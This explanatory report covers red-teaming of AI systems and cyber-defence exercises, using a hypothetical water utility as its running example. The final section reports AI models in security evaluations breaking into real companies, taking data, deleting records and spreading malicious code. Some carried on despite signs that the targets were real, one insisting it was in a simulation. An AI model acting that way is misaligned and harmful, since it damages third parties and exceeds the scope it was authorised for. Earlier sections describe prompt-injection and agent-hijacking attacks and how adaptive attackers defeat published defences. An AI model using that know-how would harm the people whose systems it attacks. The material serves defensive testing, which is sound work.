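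The testers also need rules. Google's red teams may attack only systems that its parent company owns and manages, and they never touch real customer data. They log everything they do, which helps the defenders tell a test from a real attack and see afterwards what they missed.

Before the first attempt, the testers choose the attacks and write down the goal of each, how many attempts they will make, and what result would stop the launch. They set this pass mark in advance because a manager who has already announced a launch date will find reasons to accept a bad result.

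### What to measure

The attack success rate depends on what the testers count as success. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed usually counted a harmful action only if the model also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published 0.5% leaves out about three-quarters of the harmful actions. Tarn Valley should count every harmful action, because a crew that drives to the wrong street has wasted the trip even if the assistant's reply mentions the error.

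Testers should also estimate the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, because attackers can send many emails at almost no cost. As with repeated intrusions, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for *k* independent attempts that each have a chance *p* of working.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how repeated attempts affect the success of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every goal had been equally easy, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always have succeeded, so some goals must have stayed hard to reach.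 Testers should therefore calculate the effect of repetition separately for each goal.

The goals also differed in severity. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to send the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The agent did this less often, but CAISI argues that a result this harmful deserves attention even if it is rare. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous, which an average over the five goals would hide.

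The last measure is how much useful work a defence costs. An assistant that ignores every email is perfectly secure. Wang and colleagues tested several defences on an agent that used a DeepSeek model to do everyday jobs in simulated phone apps:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Mark outside text as data (Spotlighting) | 25.0% | 80.4% |
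| Repeat the user's request after outside text (Sandwiching) | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| Hold the agent to a plan based on the request (DRIFT) | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| Control where outside data can flow (CaMeL) | 0.0% | 33.7% |

The CaMeL defence stopped every attack, but it cut the agent's score on ordinary tasks by more than half. Wang and colleagues had trouble delivering attacks to CaMeL, so this result may overstate its security. No defence they tested was both secure and useful across their three sets of tasks.

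### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a system

Downloading a list of known attacks and running them would be the cheapest way to test the assistant, but Tarn Valley might learn very little from it. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks from the contest, but chose ones that had beaten a Qwen model and failed to transfer to any closed model. If Tarn Valley ran them against one of the closed models in the contest, almost all of them would probably fail.

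Even a well-chosen list of attacks goes out of date, because developers train models against published attacks. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. A team that included testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks and measured them on others, where the rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's setting.

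Defences added around a model have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the rates rose above 90%. Attack success against Spotlighting and Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adapted ones. Both defences look much better in the table above, where the attacking model had at most 12 rounds to improve each attack. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break.

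An attacker that adapts to a defense can succeed within a few rounds where fixed attacks fail. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attacker that had six rounds and was told only how often each attack worked. In each round, a language model studied the most successful attacks so far, suggested possible reasons why others had failed, and wrote a new one. The researchers then tried the new attack on the defended agent and added the result to the ranking. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks got through. The filter also removed material that the agent needed and cut its success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

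The effect was smaller on stronger models. PIGuard's failure rate rose to only 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fixed attacks almost never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, even with no defence. When a supplier demonstrates a filter on a resistant model, the low failure rate may therefore be due to the model rather than the filter. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on a small Qwen model, where the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with the best fixed attacks to 41.8% with the best adaptive ones.

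Vague instructions made the attacks easier. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attacker succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the action and all its details. When the instruction is vague, an attack can get past the filter because it looks like just another task in the document. Instead of a vague instruction such as "Deal with this email", Tarn Valley should tell the assistant to decide whether an email reports a fault and, if so, to fill in the place and type of fault.

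Tests of the same model can produce very different results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded against the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.94% of attempts in OpenAI's tests, while Wang and colleagues recorded a success rate of more than 20% in the simulated phone apps. OpenAI averaged over attempts in its own test environments, whereas Wang and colleagues counted how often the best attack they had found for each task worked. Tarn Valley has to run its own test because neither number predicts what will happen there.

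### Testing the email assistant

The results in this example are invented. Tarn Valley hires two testers for two weeks. They make 200 attempts at each of five goals, revising their emails as they go. The authority expects to notice an attacker by about the twentieth hostile email, so it uses 20 tries for the repeated measure.

The assistant must meet three conditions before launch. If an attacker's goal would cause serious harm, the testers must never achieve it, and ordinary software outside the model must block the action even if the model obeys the attacker. If the goal would cause moderate harm, the testers' chance of achieving it within 20 emails must be below 10%. The assistant must also correctly handle at least 90% of 300 genuine past emails from which customers' names have been removed.

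| Attacker's goal | Harm | Successes in 200 | Chance within 20 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain another customer's details | Serious | 4 | 33% |
| Cancel another customer's repair | Serious | 3 | 26% |
| Hide another customer's report of bad water | Serious | 0 | 0% |
| Get emergency priority for a minor fault | Moderate | 18 | 85% |
| Open dozens of orders with one email | Moderate | 11 | 68% |

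The assistant handles 279 of the 300 genuine emails correctly, or 93%, but fails on all five goals. It fails even on hiding a report of bad water, where none of the 200 attempts succeeded, because nothing outside the model would have stopped the attack. By the method used for the cyber ranges, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.8%, which would give an attacker a 31% chance of hiding such a report within 20 emails.

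The authority postpones the launch and changes what the assistant is able to do:

- The assistant can no longer cancel orders.
- It can open only the record that matches the sender's verified email address.
- It reads each email separately, so one message can't affect how it handles another.
- The mail system sends every report to the water-quality team's queue before the assistant reads it.
- The ordering system accepts one order per email.
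- A dispatcher has to approve emergency priority, and sees the customer's original words.

The testers try again with attacks written for the new design. They fail on four of the five goals. On the fifth, the assistant recommends emergency priority for a minor fault in 17 of 200 attempts, almost as often as before. The dispatcher, who doesn't know which emails are tests, approves one of these recommendations. That gives an attacker about a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 20 emails, which only just passes. The assistant now handles 273 of the genuine emails correctly, or 91%. Most of the new failures involve customers who wrote from an address the authority didn't have on file.

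The model is almost as easy to fool as it was two weeks earlier, but an attacker who fools it can now do much less. The 9.5% estimate is unreliable because it rests on one success in 200, so for the first month the authority runs the assistant only during office hours and has the clerk check every order.

### Testing the pump-fault predictor

The tests for the fault predictor concern sensor data because it reads no emails. The attacker in its threat model can alter readings on their way from the pumps and wants to hide a failing pump until it breaks. This attacker could be, for example, an intruder in the historian or a dishonest maintenance contractor.

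The testers alter copies of recordings from 40 past pump failures. The predictor always produces the same output for the same readings, so they vary the pump, the season and the size of the change instead of repeating a test. They also run the predictor on healthy pumps to count false alarms.

In these invented results, the predictor gives at least two days' warning of 34 of the 40 failures when the data is genuine. With one vibration sensor altered, it catches 31. When the testers change the vibration and temperature readings together so that they agree, it catches 9. When they substitute old readings from a healthy pump, it catches 2. They also add some mislabelled failures to the training data and retrain the predictor, which then catches 21 with genuine readings.

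The authority limits how it uses the predictions because no change to the alarm threshold would fix the replay result. It can inspect a pump early after a warning, but it never postpones an inspection because of a healthy result. An engineer also checks each pump once a month with a handheld meter that has no network connection. Each retrained version of the model has to pass the test on the original 40 recordings before it replaces the old one.

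### People and automated attackers

Tarn Valley's testers could also have used software to write the attacks. OpenAI compared one such program, GPT-Red, with people on its own copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The gap partly reflects effort, because contestants could choose which scenarios and models to attack and had no reason to cover them all, but thorough coverage is also a major advantage of using software.

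People did better in tests that Nasr and colleagues ran nine months earlier. More than 500 people took part in an online contest and together beat every scenario, while the fixed attacks beat none. Nasr and colleagues concluded that human experts still routinely outperformed automated methods. GPT-Red's results suggest that this is no longer true of the best automated attackers, at least for predefined goals.

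The contest behind Dziemian and colleagues' paper offered $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 for each successful attack, not counting the organisers' time. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and training it took as much computing power as some of the company's largest runs for refining its models. A small organisation can more easily afford a search like Ma and colleagues', which used a rented language model and six rounds per attack.

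Automated attackers can fail for reasons unrelated to the target's security. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a GPT model succeeded as the attacker only 29% of the time because it often refused to write the attacks. Three other models succeeded at least 50% of the time. An automated search can also stall if every early attempt fails, because it has nothing to learn from. This happened in *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, and the researchers declined to count the failed search as evidence that their defence was robust. A supplier trying to sell a system might present a similar failure as evidence that the system is secure.

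An automated attacker also pursues only the goals it has been given. A person testing Tarn Valley's assistant might notice that its replies reveal which houses are empty, even if nobody had thought to list that as a goal. But people vary greatly in skill and tend to repeat whatever has worked. In the contest, one participant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so the models might have looked safer if that person had not taken part.

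Small organisations can reuse the attacks that skilled attackers find, provided they choose the right ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten the Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out the same one-way pattern. Tarn Valley should therefore ask its testers to start with attacks that beat the strongest models, and then adapt them.

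### Testing again after every change

MITRE argues for recurring tests during a system's development as well as its use. Attacks change, and so does a model's resistance to them. An early version of GPT-Red found a new kind of direct attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The attack works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI trained the newer model against such attacks. But a customer can't assume that every update will be an improvement, and a new version may also handle ordinary emails differently.

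Tarn Valley keeps every email that fooled the assistant and automatically reruns the whole set whenever the supplier updates the model or someone edits its instructions. The rerun takes an hour and shows whether an old weakness has come back. It can't reveal new ones, so the authority also brings the testers back once a year and whenever the assistant gains a new power or source of information. If a manager later asks for the assistant to issue refunds, for example, the authority would threat-model it as a new system.

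### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty to test between developers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, whose models a water authority might use, to carry out and document adversarial testing. Articles 9 and 15 cover high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in the supply of water. Providers must test these systems before use against measures and thresholds set in advance, though the Act leaves the thresholds to the provider. They must also protect the systems, where appropriate, against data poisoning and evasion. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

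If Tarn Valley were in the EU, its fault predictor might count as a safety component, depending on what happens when a pump fails. The email assistant probably wouldn't count as one, although a hidden report of bad water could do more harm than a broken pump.

In the United States, a January notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. CAISI may use the answers in its evaluations and technical guidelines, but the notice doesn't require anyone to run tests. The FBI's recommendation on human approval, described earlier, isn't binding either.

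China sets numerical pass marks for generative AI services. Its basic security requirements, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. October 2025 guidelines for government bodies add that language models should have a supporting role.

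The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea that other countries could copy. But the question bank mainly tests for unacceptable content, such as illegal or discriminatory answers, so Tarn Valley's assistant could answer all 2,000 questions perfectly and still cancel a neighbour's repair.

### Does passing prove that a system is safe?

Passing a red-team test does not prove that an AI system will be reliable once deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, about its tests of the model's alignment, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Spring and Bawa point out that conventional software has a similar limit, since no general method can prove in advance how every possible program will behave.

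Passing a red-team test can do harm if managers treat the pass as a certificate of safety. The danger is greater when the pass rests on the model's resistance to attack, which the next clever wording may overcome, than when it rests on the model's permissions. At Tarn Valley, an engineer can look at the assistant's account and see that it lacks permission to cancel an order, without running 200 attempts.

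Defences that restrict an agent's actions have had less adversarial testing than filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that researchers trust them mainly because of fixed tests, the same kind of evidence that once made filters look strong. In encouraging results from Ma and colleagues, three of these defences kept the adaptive attacker's success rate at or below 11% for every type of task. The results are only partly independent, because some of the same researchers had helped design two of the three.

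Rules can also contain mistakes. If the mail system matches customers by surname instead of by full address, the limit on records will fail whenever two customers share a surname, and more training will not help the model detect the error. The testers should attack the rules as well as the model. The authority should also keep the clerk's old procedure working, so that it can switch the assistant off when somebody finds an attack that the testers missed.

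## How do public bodies and operators rehearse an attack?

In early 2025, ransomware closed Cleveland Municipal Court in Ohio for a week. According to CivAI's *AI in Local Government*, employees had to work without internet access, background checks stopped, and the court rescheduled dozens of trials. The court took more than three weeks to resume normal operations. A penetration test might have found the weakness that let the attackers in, but it wouldn't have shown how the court would work without its computers or who would decide which hearings couldn't wait.

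A rehearsal shows who makes each decision, whether they have the authority to make it, how long they take, and what happens to the public service in the meantime. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) points out that a completed security assessment can't establish whether defences and response procedures will work together.

Suppose the technician on duty has to decide whether to cut off Tarn Valley's billing contractor during an attack. Cutting it off would stop card payments and delay the weekly file that lists which households get lower bills. The finance director knows about the file, but nobody has told the technician. The press officer first hears of the problem from a journalist.

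In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky report that exercises showed their documented reporting process left out some team members and outside contacts, which could have slowed the response to a real attack. They also suggest checking that the emergency call list is up to date, since one wrong number can waste half an hour in the middle of the night.

### From a meeting room to a live attack

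In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an incident in stages, and the participants say what they would do given what they know so far. At Tarn Valley, the exercise might begin with forty failed logins. Ten minutes later, the facilitator announces that the website assistant is giving wrong advice about boiling water, and then that a reporter is on the phone. An observer records each decision and how long it took.

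The first US federal tabletop exercise on an attack against an AI system took place in June 2024. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency plans with companies and other governments, held it at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise, including staff from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Clayton Romans of CISA said it helped the agency identify the right contacts at companies, and helped companies identify theirs in government.

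CISA used the lessons to draft a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. In a second exercise, it tested the draft with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The agency published the finished playbook in January 2025. It has also released the first scenario for other organisations to use.

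A live exercise tests whether people can do what they say they would do in a tabletop exercise. A red team attacks working systems while a blue team defends them. The largest live exercise is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia has organised every year since 2010. NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes the April 2026 exercise, in which more than 4,000 people from 41 countries took part. The 16 teams had two days to defend a fictional ally, Berylia, against about 8,000 attacks on systems that included power grids, 5G networks and elections. They also had to deal with international law, public communication and national decisions.

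The power system had nearly 70 physical pieces of industrial control equipment, including controllers, connected to 100 virtual machines, according to SANS Institute (2026), the training company that built it. The national grid was simulated, but the teams had to keep generating power for it during the attack. This makes some obvious responses risky, because a team that disconnects a controller to get rid of an intruder may also lose control of a turbine.

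A joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first in Locked Shields 2026, according to LMT Group's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The ranking doesn't show how many attacks the winners stopped, or whether teams are improving from year to year. A representative of the NATO centre said the most novel lesson was about large language models, calling them a "massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence, but gave no figures (Rozouvan, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026).

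### Exercises with AI attackers

On 27 April 2026, the US Army invited 14 senior security executives from technology companies to a half-day tabletop exercise at the Pentagon. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapt faster than human defenders could respond. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to work on, none of them a specific product, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). He distinguished between human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed". Rehearsals are especially good at measuring the last of these, which matters because software that spots an intruder in a second is of little use if the organisation takes four hours to act.

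Slow decisions were also a problem in three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). At each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the first round, the officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring the developer no longer helped.

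The officials had not agreed in advance when such attacks would become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they couldn't tell which needed help first. Tarn Valley could avoid the same delay with a written rule, for example that any unexplained change to a chlorine setting counts as an emergency, whoever is on duty.

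In July, an AI agent played the attacker in a tabletop exercise for members of the US House of Representatives. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the scenario, a 2027 crisis over Taiwan in which the members had to protect American transport. The agent, also called Red Kraken, was trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets. Five were conventional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as prompt injection and the software that plans shipments. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens there than its opponent.

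The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, causing three to five days of disruption. After the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it also attacked logistics software and IT suppliers. In the third move, it targeted undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, to corrupt the information people use to make decisions.

The rules partly explain this behaviour. If the defenders put four tokens on ports, the attacker needs seven to win there but only three to win an undefended target, so any sensible opponent would look for gaps in the defence. A single game of three moves can't show how well a trained agent mimics Beijing without a comparison to real Chinese decisions, although CSIS concludes that it did. The agent is more useful for testing plans, because planners can replay the same crisis a hundred times with different defences.

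The NATO centre also uses AI agents in Crossed Swords, an exercise in offensive and defensive operations. About 240 people from 40 countries attended in 2025 (Dall and Hladky, 2025, *Exercise Crossed Swords*). The November 2026 exercise introduced AI agents and OpenAI technology (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*).

### Three hours against four

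In Microsoft's fastest recorded cases, intruders gained privileged access in less than three hours. Suppose Tarn Valley now sends night-time alarms to an on-call technician's phone, so they no longer wait for the duty engineer at seven. The authority times the new process in a drill in which an intruder comes in through the contractor's connection at one in the morning:

| Time | What happens | Length of step |
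|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Intruder logs in | – |
| 1:40 | Monitoring software raises an alarm | 40 minutes |
| 2:10 | Technician wakes up and logs in | 30 minutes |
| 2:55 | Technician decides the intrusion is real | 45 minutes |
| 4:00 | Intruder gains administrator access | – |
| 4:15 | Technician reaches a manager who can approve the shutdown | 80 minutes |
| 5:00 | Technician finishes blocking the account and the connection | 45 minutes |

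The response takes four hours, so the intruder has administrator access for an hour before anyone cuts the connection. The authority considers several changes:

| Change | Time to containment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 1 hour too late |
| Alarm sounds 30 minutes earlier | 3 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes too late |
| Technician is already awake and logged in | 3 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes too late |
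| Technician can act without a manager | 2 hours 40 minutes | 20 minutes to spare |
| Technician can act alone and has practised the shutdown | 2 hours 5 minutes | 55 minutes to spare |
| Software blocks the account and connection a minute after the alarm | 41 minutes | 2 hours 19 minutes to spare |

A faster alarm and a night shift would together save an hour, only enough for the authority to match the intruder's time. Letting the technician act without a manager would save 80 minutes and cost almost nothing, which supports CISA's advice to name in advance who may take emergency measures. CISA also recommends testing those measures beforehand, which would have helped in the drill, where the technician spent much of the last 45 minutes looking for the right procedure.

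Twenty minutes is still a small margin. An intruder who needs only two and a half hours would succeed, and so might a quieter one who doesn't set off an alarm until 3:30, because waking the technician would then use up all the remaining time. The FBI therefore recommends automating core containment actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and having security staff review them afterwards.

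### The cost of a false alarm

Automatic containment will sometimes lock out innocent people. Suppose Tarn Valley's system reacts to all six real attacks in a year and also to 70 harmless events. About 92% of its actions would then be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the software cuts off. The figures below are invented:

| What the software cuts off | False alarms a year | Cost of each | Yearly cost |
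|---|---|---|---|
| One employee's account | 50 | £40 | £2,000 |
| The contractor's connection | 10 | £3,000 | £30,000 |
| The link to the treatment works | 10 | £20,000 | £200,000 |

In the earlier ransomware estimate, Tarn Valley had an expected loss of about £330,000 a year after separating its networks. If automatic containment halved that loss, it would save about £165,000 a year. False alarms involving accounts and the contractor's connection would cost £32,000, so automating containment for both is likely to be worthwhile.

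Automatically cutting the link to the treatment works would cost more than the entire saving. The works would keep running on their own controllers, but the authority would have to send extra operators to both sites and check the equipment before reconnecting it. So the authority leaves the decision to the technician, who has permission to cut the link at any hour.

A quick review makes false alarms cheaper. Cutting off the contractor's connection for ten minutes might cost very little, but leaving it off from Friday night to Monday morning could cost far more than £3,000. The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the action as well as investigate it.

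Attackers could also trigger the containment themselves. If a few wrong passwords were enough to lock an account, an attacker could lock out the whole staff by entering wrong passwords for everyone. Tarn Valley should limit how many accounts the software can block in an hour without a person's approval, and keep a separate emergency account for the technician.

### Turning the results into repairs

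A rehearsal usually reveals more problems than an organisation can fix at once. Removing systems from the internet is a good first step because an AI agent can easily try hundreds of login pages, including ones the owner has forgotten. CISA recommends other protections for systems that have to stay online. The FBI's list of systems to check includes supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and applications that individual departments set up. Tarn Valley needs its benefits portal but can shut down the old supplier website.

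The FBI also advises against repairing flaws simply in order of severity score. Suppose a red team finds five routes to Tarn Valley's chlorine controls, four of which rely on the backup system's unnecessary administrator privileges. An auditor has rated those privileges a moderate problem, and the two flaws rated critical are on a canteen menu screen that connects to nothing else. Removing the privileges first would close four routes, so it would protect the controls more than fixing the screen. The consulting firm Deloitte similarly recommends ranking flaws by their effect on public services.

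A stolen permanent key to the backup system works until somebody notices the theft. The FBI recommends replacing such keys with short-lived ones that allow only a particular task. Expiry limits how long a stolen key is useful, but an AI agent may use the key within seconds, so restricting what the key can do matters more. A key that can only add new backups can't read old ones or change an administrator's password.

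CISA recommends separating networks to contain an intruder, and a technical test can check whether the separation works. A rehearsal can also check whether a water treatment plant can run while disconnected from the office network. If operators set the chlorine dose from a spreadsheet on that network, they will need a copy elsewhere before anyone can safely cut the connection.

CISA also tells organisations to practise preserving evidence and to store logs on a separate, protected system. In a drill, a technician might restore a damaged server but erase the only record of how the intruder got in, so the intruder could return by the same route.

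### Checking that the repairs work

In a purple-team exercise, the attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) work together. The red team carries out one step of an attack and explains what it did. The blue team checks whether its tools detected the step, changes an alarm or a setting if necessary, and asks the red team to repeat it. The defenders learn what they missed within minutes, whereas after an ordinary red-team test they may not find out for weeks.

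Suppose Tarn Valley tries 12 steps this way. Four set off an alarm, five appear only in the logs, and three leave no trace. The technician can write new alarm rules for the five in the logs that afternoon, but the other three need extra logging first. If the new rules work when the red team repeats the steps, nine of the 12 will set off an alarm. However, everyone in the room expected an attack, so the authority still needs an unannounced drill to learn whether the night staff would respond.

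These checks go out of date whenever someone changes the network. The FBI points out that traditional penetration tests are often periodic and measure defences only against attacks at human speed. It recommends automated testing to find routes to higher privileges before attackers do. If mistakes appear at random times and the tests can detect them, a yearly test finds them after six months on average and a weekly test after three and a half days.

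Automated tests can also confirm repairs, which Deloitte recommends because a closed repair ticket shows only that somebody marked the job as finished. At Tarn Valley, a weekly test could find the backup system's excessive privileges soon after a technician grants them. It can't show whether the finance director would object to cutting the contractor's connection, so the authority still needs exercises with people.

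### What a small public body can manage

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. Tarn Valley's entire IT department could be that size. Its old controllers also need replacing, and the same budget pays for both new controllers and night staff.

In a 2026 survey by Deloitte and the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, 22% of US state security chiefs were extremely or very confident that they could secure public data, down from 48% in 2022. The share who were "not very confident" in the abilities of local governments, colleges and universities rose from 35% to 63%. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026) adds that 47% lacked confidence that they could fend off AI-enabled attacks. These figures measure opinion rather than performance, but security chiefs probably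 know their own weaknesses well.

Sharing services would help with staffing. If 20 small utilities shared one night desk with five employees, each would pay for a quarter of a job. Deloitte reports that about a fifth of US states are moving towards "whole-of-state" arrangements, in which local governments, schools and hospitals share monitoring, incident response and recovery. The shared team would need permission to act on each member's network, because phoning managers for approval would use up the time it saved. It would also need a plan for attacks on several members at once.

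Organisations can share cyber ranges as well. In May 2026, US soldiers, including members of the Maryland National Guard, practised defending simulated power and rail networks at a range in Tallinn, with Estonian forces as the attackers. West and Gologorsky argue that teams don't need an exact copy of their own network to train effectively. A group of water utilities could therefore practise on one generic treatment plant. Tarn Valley would still need a copy of its own connections to find out whether an attacker could reach its chlorine controls.

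A US executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs CISA to make security tools easier to obtain for state and local authorities, rural hospitals and local utilities. These tools may include advanced AI models where appropriate. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the repairs. Companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

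The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Analysts quoted in Hsiao's *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (2026) saw no shortage of flaws but asked whether owners would fix them, so getting repairs made may be a bigger difficulty than finding more flaws. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). When it launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. That protection matters because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker.

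*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. For an American utility the size of Tarn Valley, a short list of confirmed, urgent flaws would save a lot of reading. But a national list can't show which flaws an attacker could use to reach the utility's own pumps, and somebody still has to test each update and stop the equipment to install it.

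CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls on Congress to fund this work at local utilities. It also cautions that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings, so a small utility has good reason to ask for a trial before buying. CSIS separately supports bills that would extend state and local cybersecurity grants until 2035 and restore a national centre through which states share warnings.

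### Do exercises improve real responses?

There is good evidence that exercises reveal mistakes, but little evidence that they improve responses to real attacks. West and Gologorsky say that repeated practice builds confidence and helps teams adapt. To show how a manager could measure progress, they give a hypothetical example of an analyst who completes a task with 50% accuracy in four hours, then a comparable task 24 days later with 75% accuracy in three. Even a real improvement of that size might partly reflect familiarity with the test.

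To test whether exercises help, researchers could choose at random which half of 40 small utilities trains first. Comparing organisations that already hold exercises with those that don't would be misleading, because the first group probably has more money and staff. After six months, all 40 utilities would face the same unannounced drill, and researchers would compare how long each took to contain the intruder and how long customers went without service. The other half would then train too.

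Such a study would need common measures. FedScoop's commentary proposes shared exercise criteria for agencies and infrastructure operators. Tarn Valley could begin by recording the same two times in each drill and varying the scenario so that staff can't rely on remembered answers. If containment takes four hours in March and two in September, the process has probably improved. To find out whether improvement in drills carries over to real attacks, researchers would need to follow many utilities for several years, because each has few serious incidents and an easy attack can make a poor response look good.

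## What harm can the tests themselves cause?

If Tarn Valley tested its network every week with an AI attacker, it would be running hacking software on a network connected to a working water supply. Testing of this kind caused harm in two ways in 2026: several AI models broke into real companies during tests, and attackers started using ARTEX, a tool its author had published for authorised testers.

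### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. Each began with a capture-the-flag exercise built for Anthropic by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. The prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could search, and neither company noticed the problem during runs of 10 to 34 hours.

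Models from Meta, Google and OpenAI also broke into real systems during tests:

| Model | Known harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took one company's user data and deleted records | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious program online that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Carried on, insisting it was in a simulation |
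| Anthropic research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties | Not yet studied in depth |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into one unnamed organisation | Not disclosed |
| Google's Gemini | Broke into three companies, reportedly taking no data | Stopped |
| Two OpenAI models | Took data, credentials and private code from Hugging Face | Carried on until Hugging Face stopped them |

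Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. It contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The first review missed a fourth incident, from January, which turned up in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

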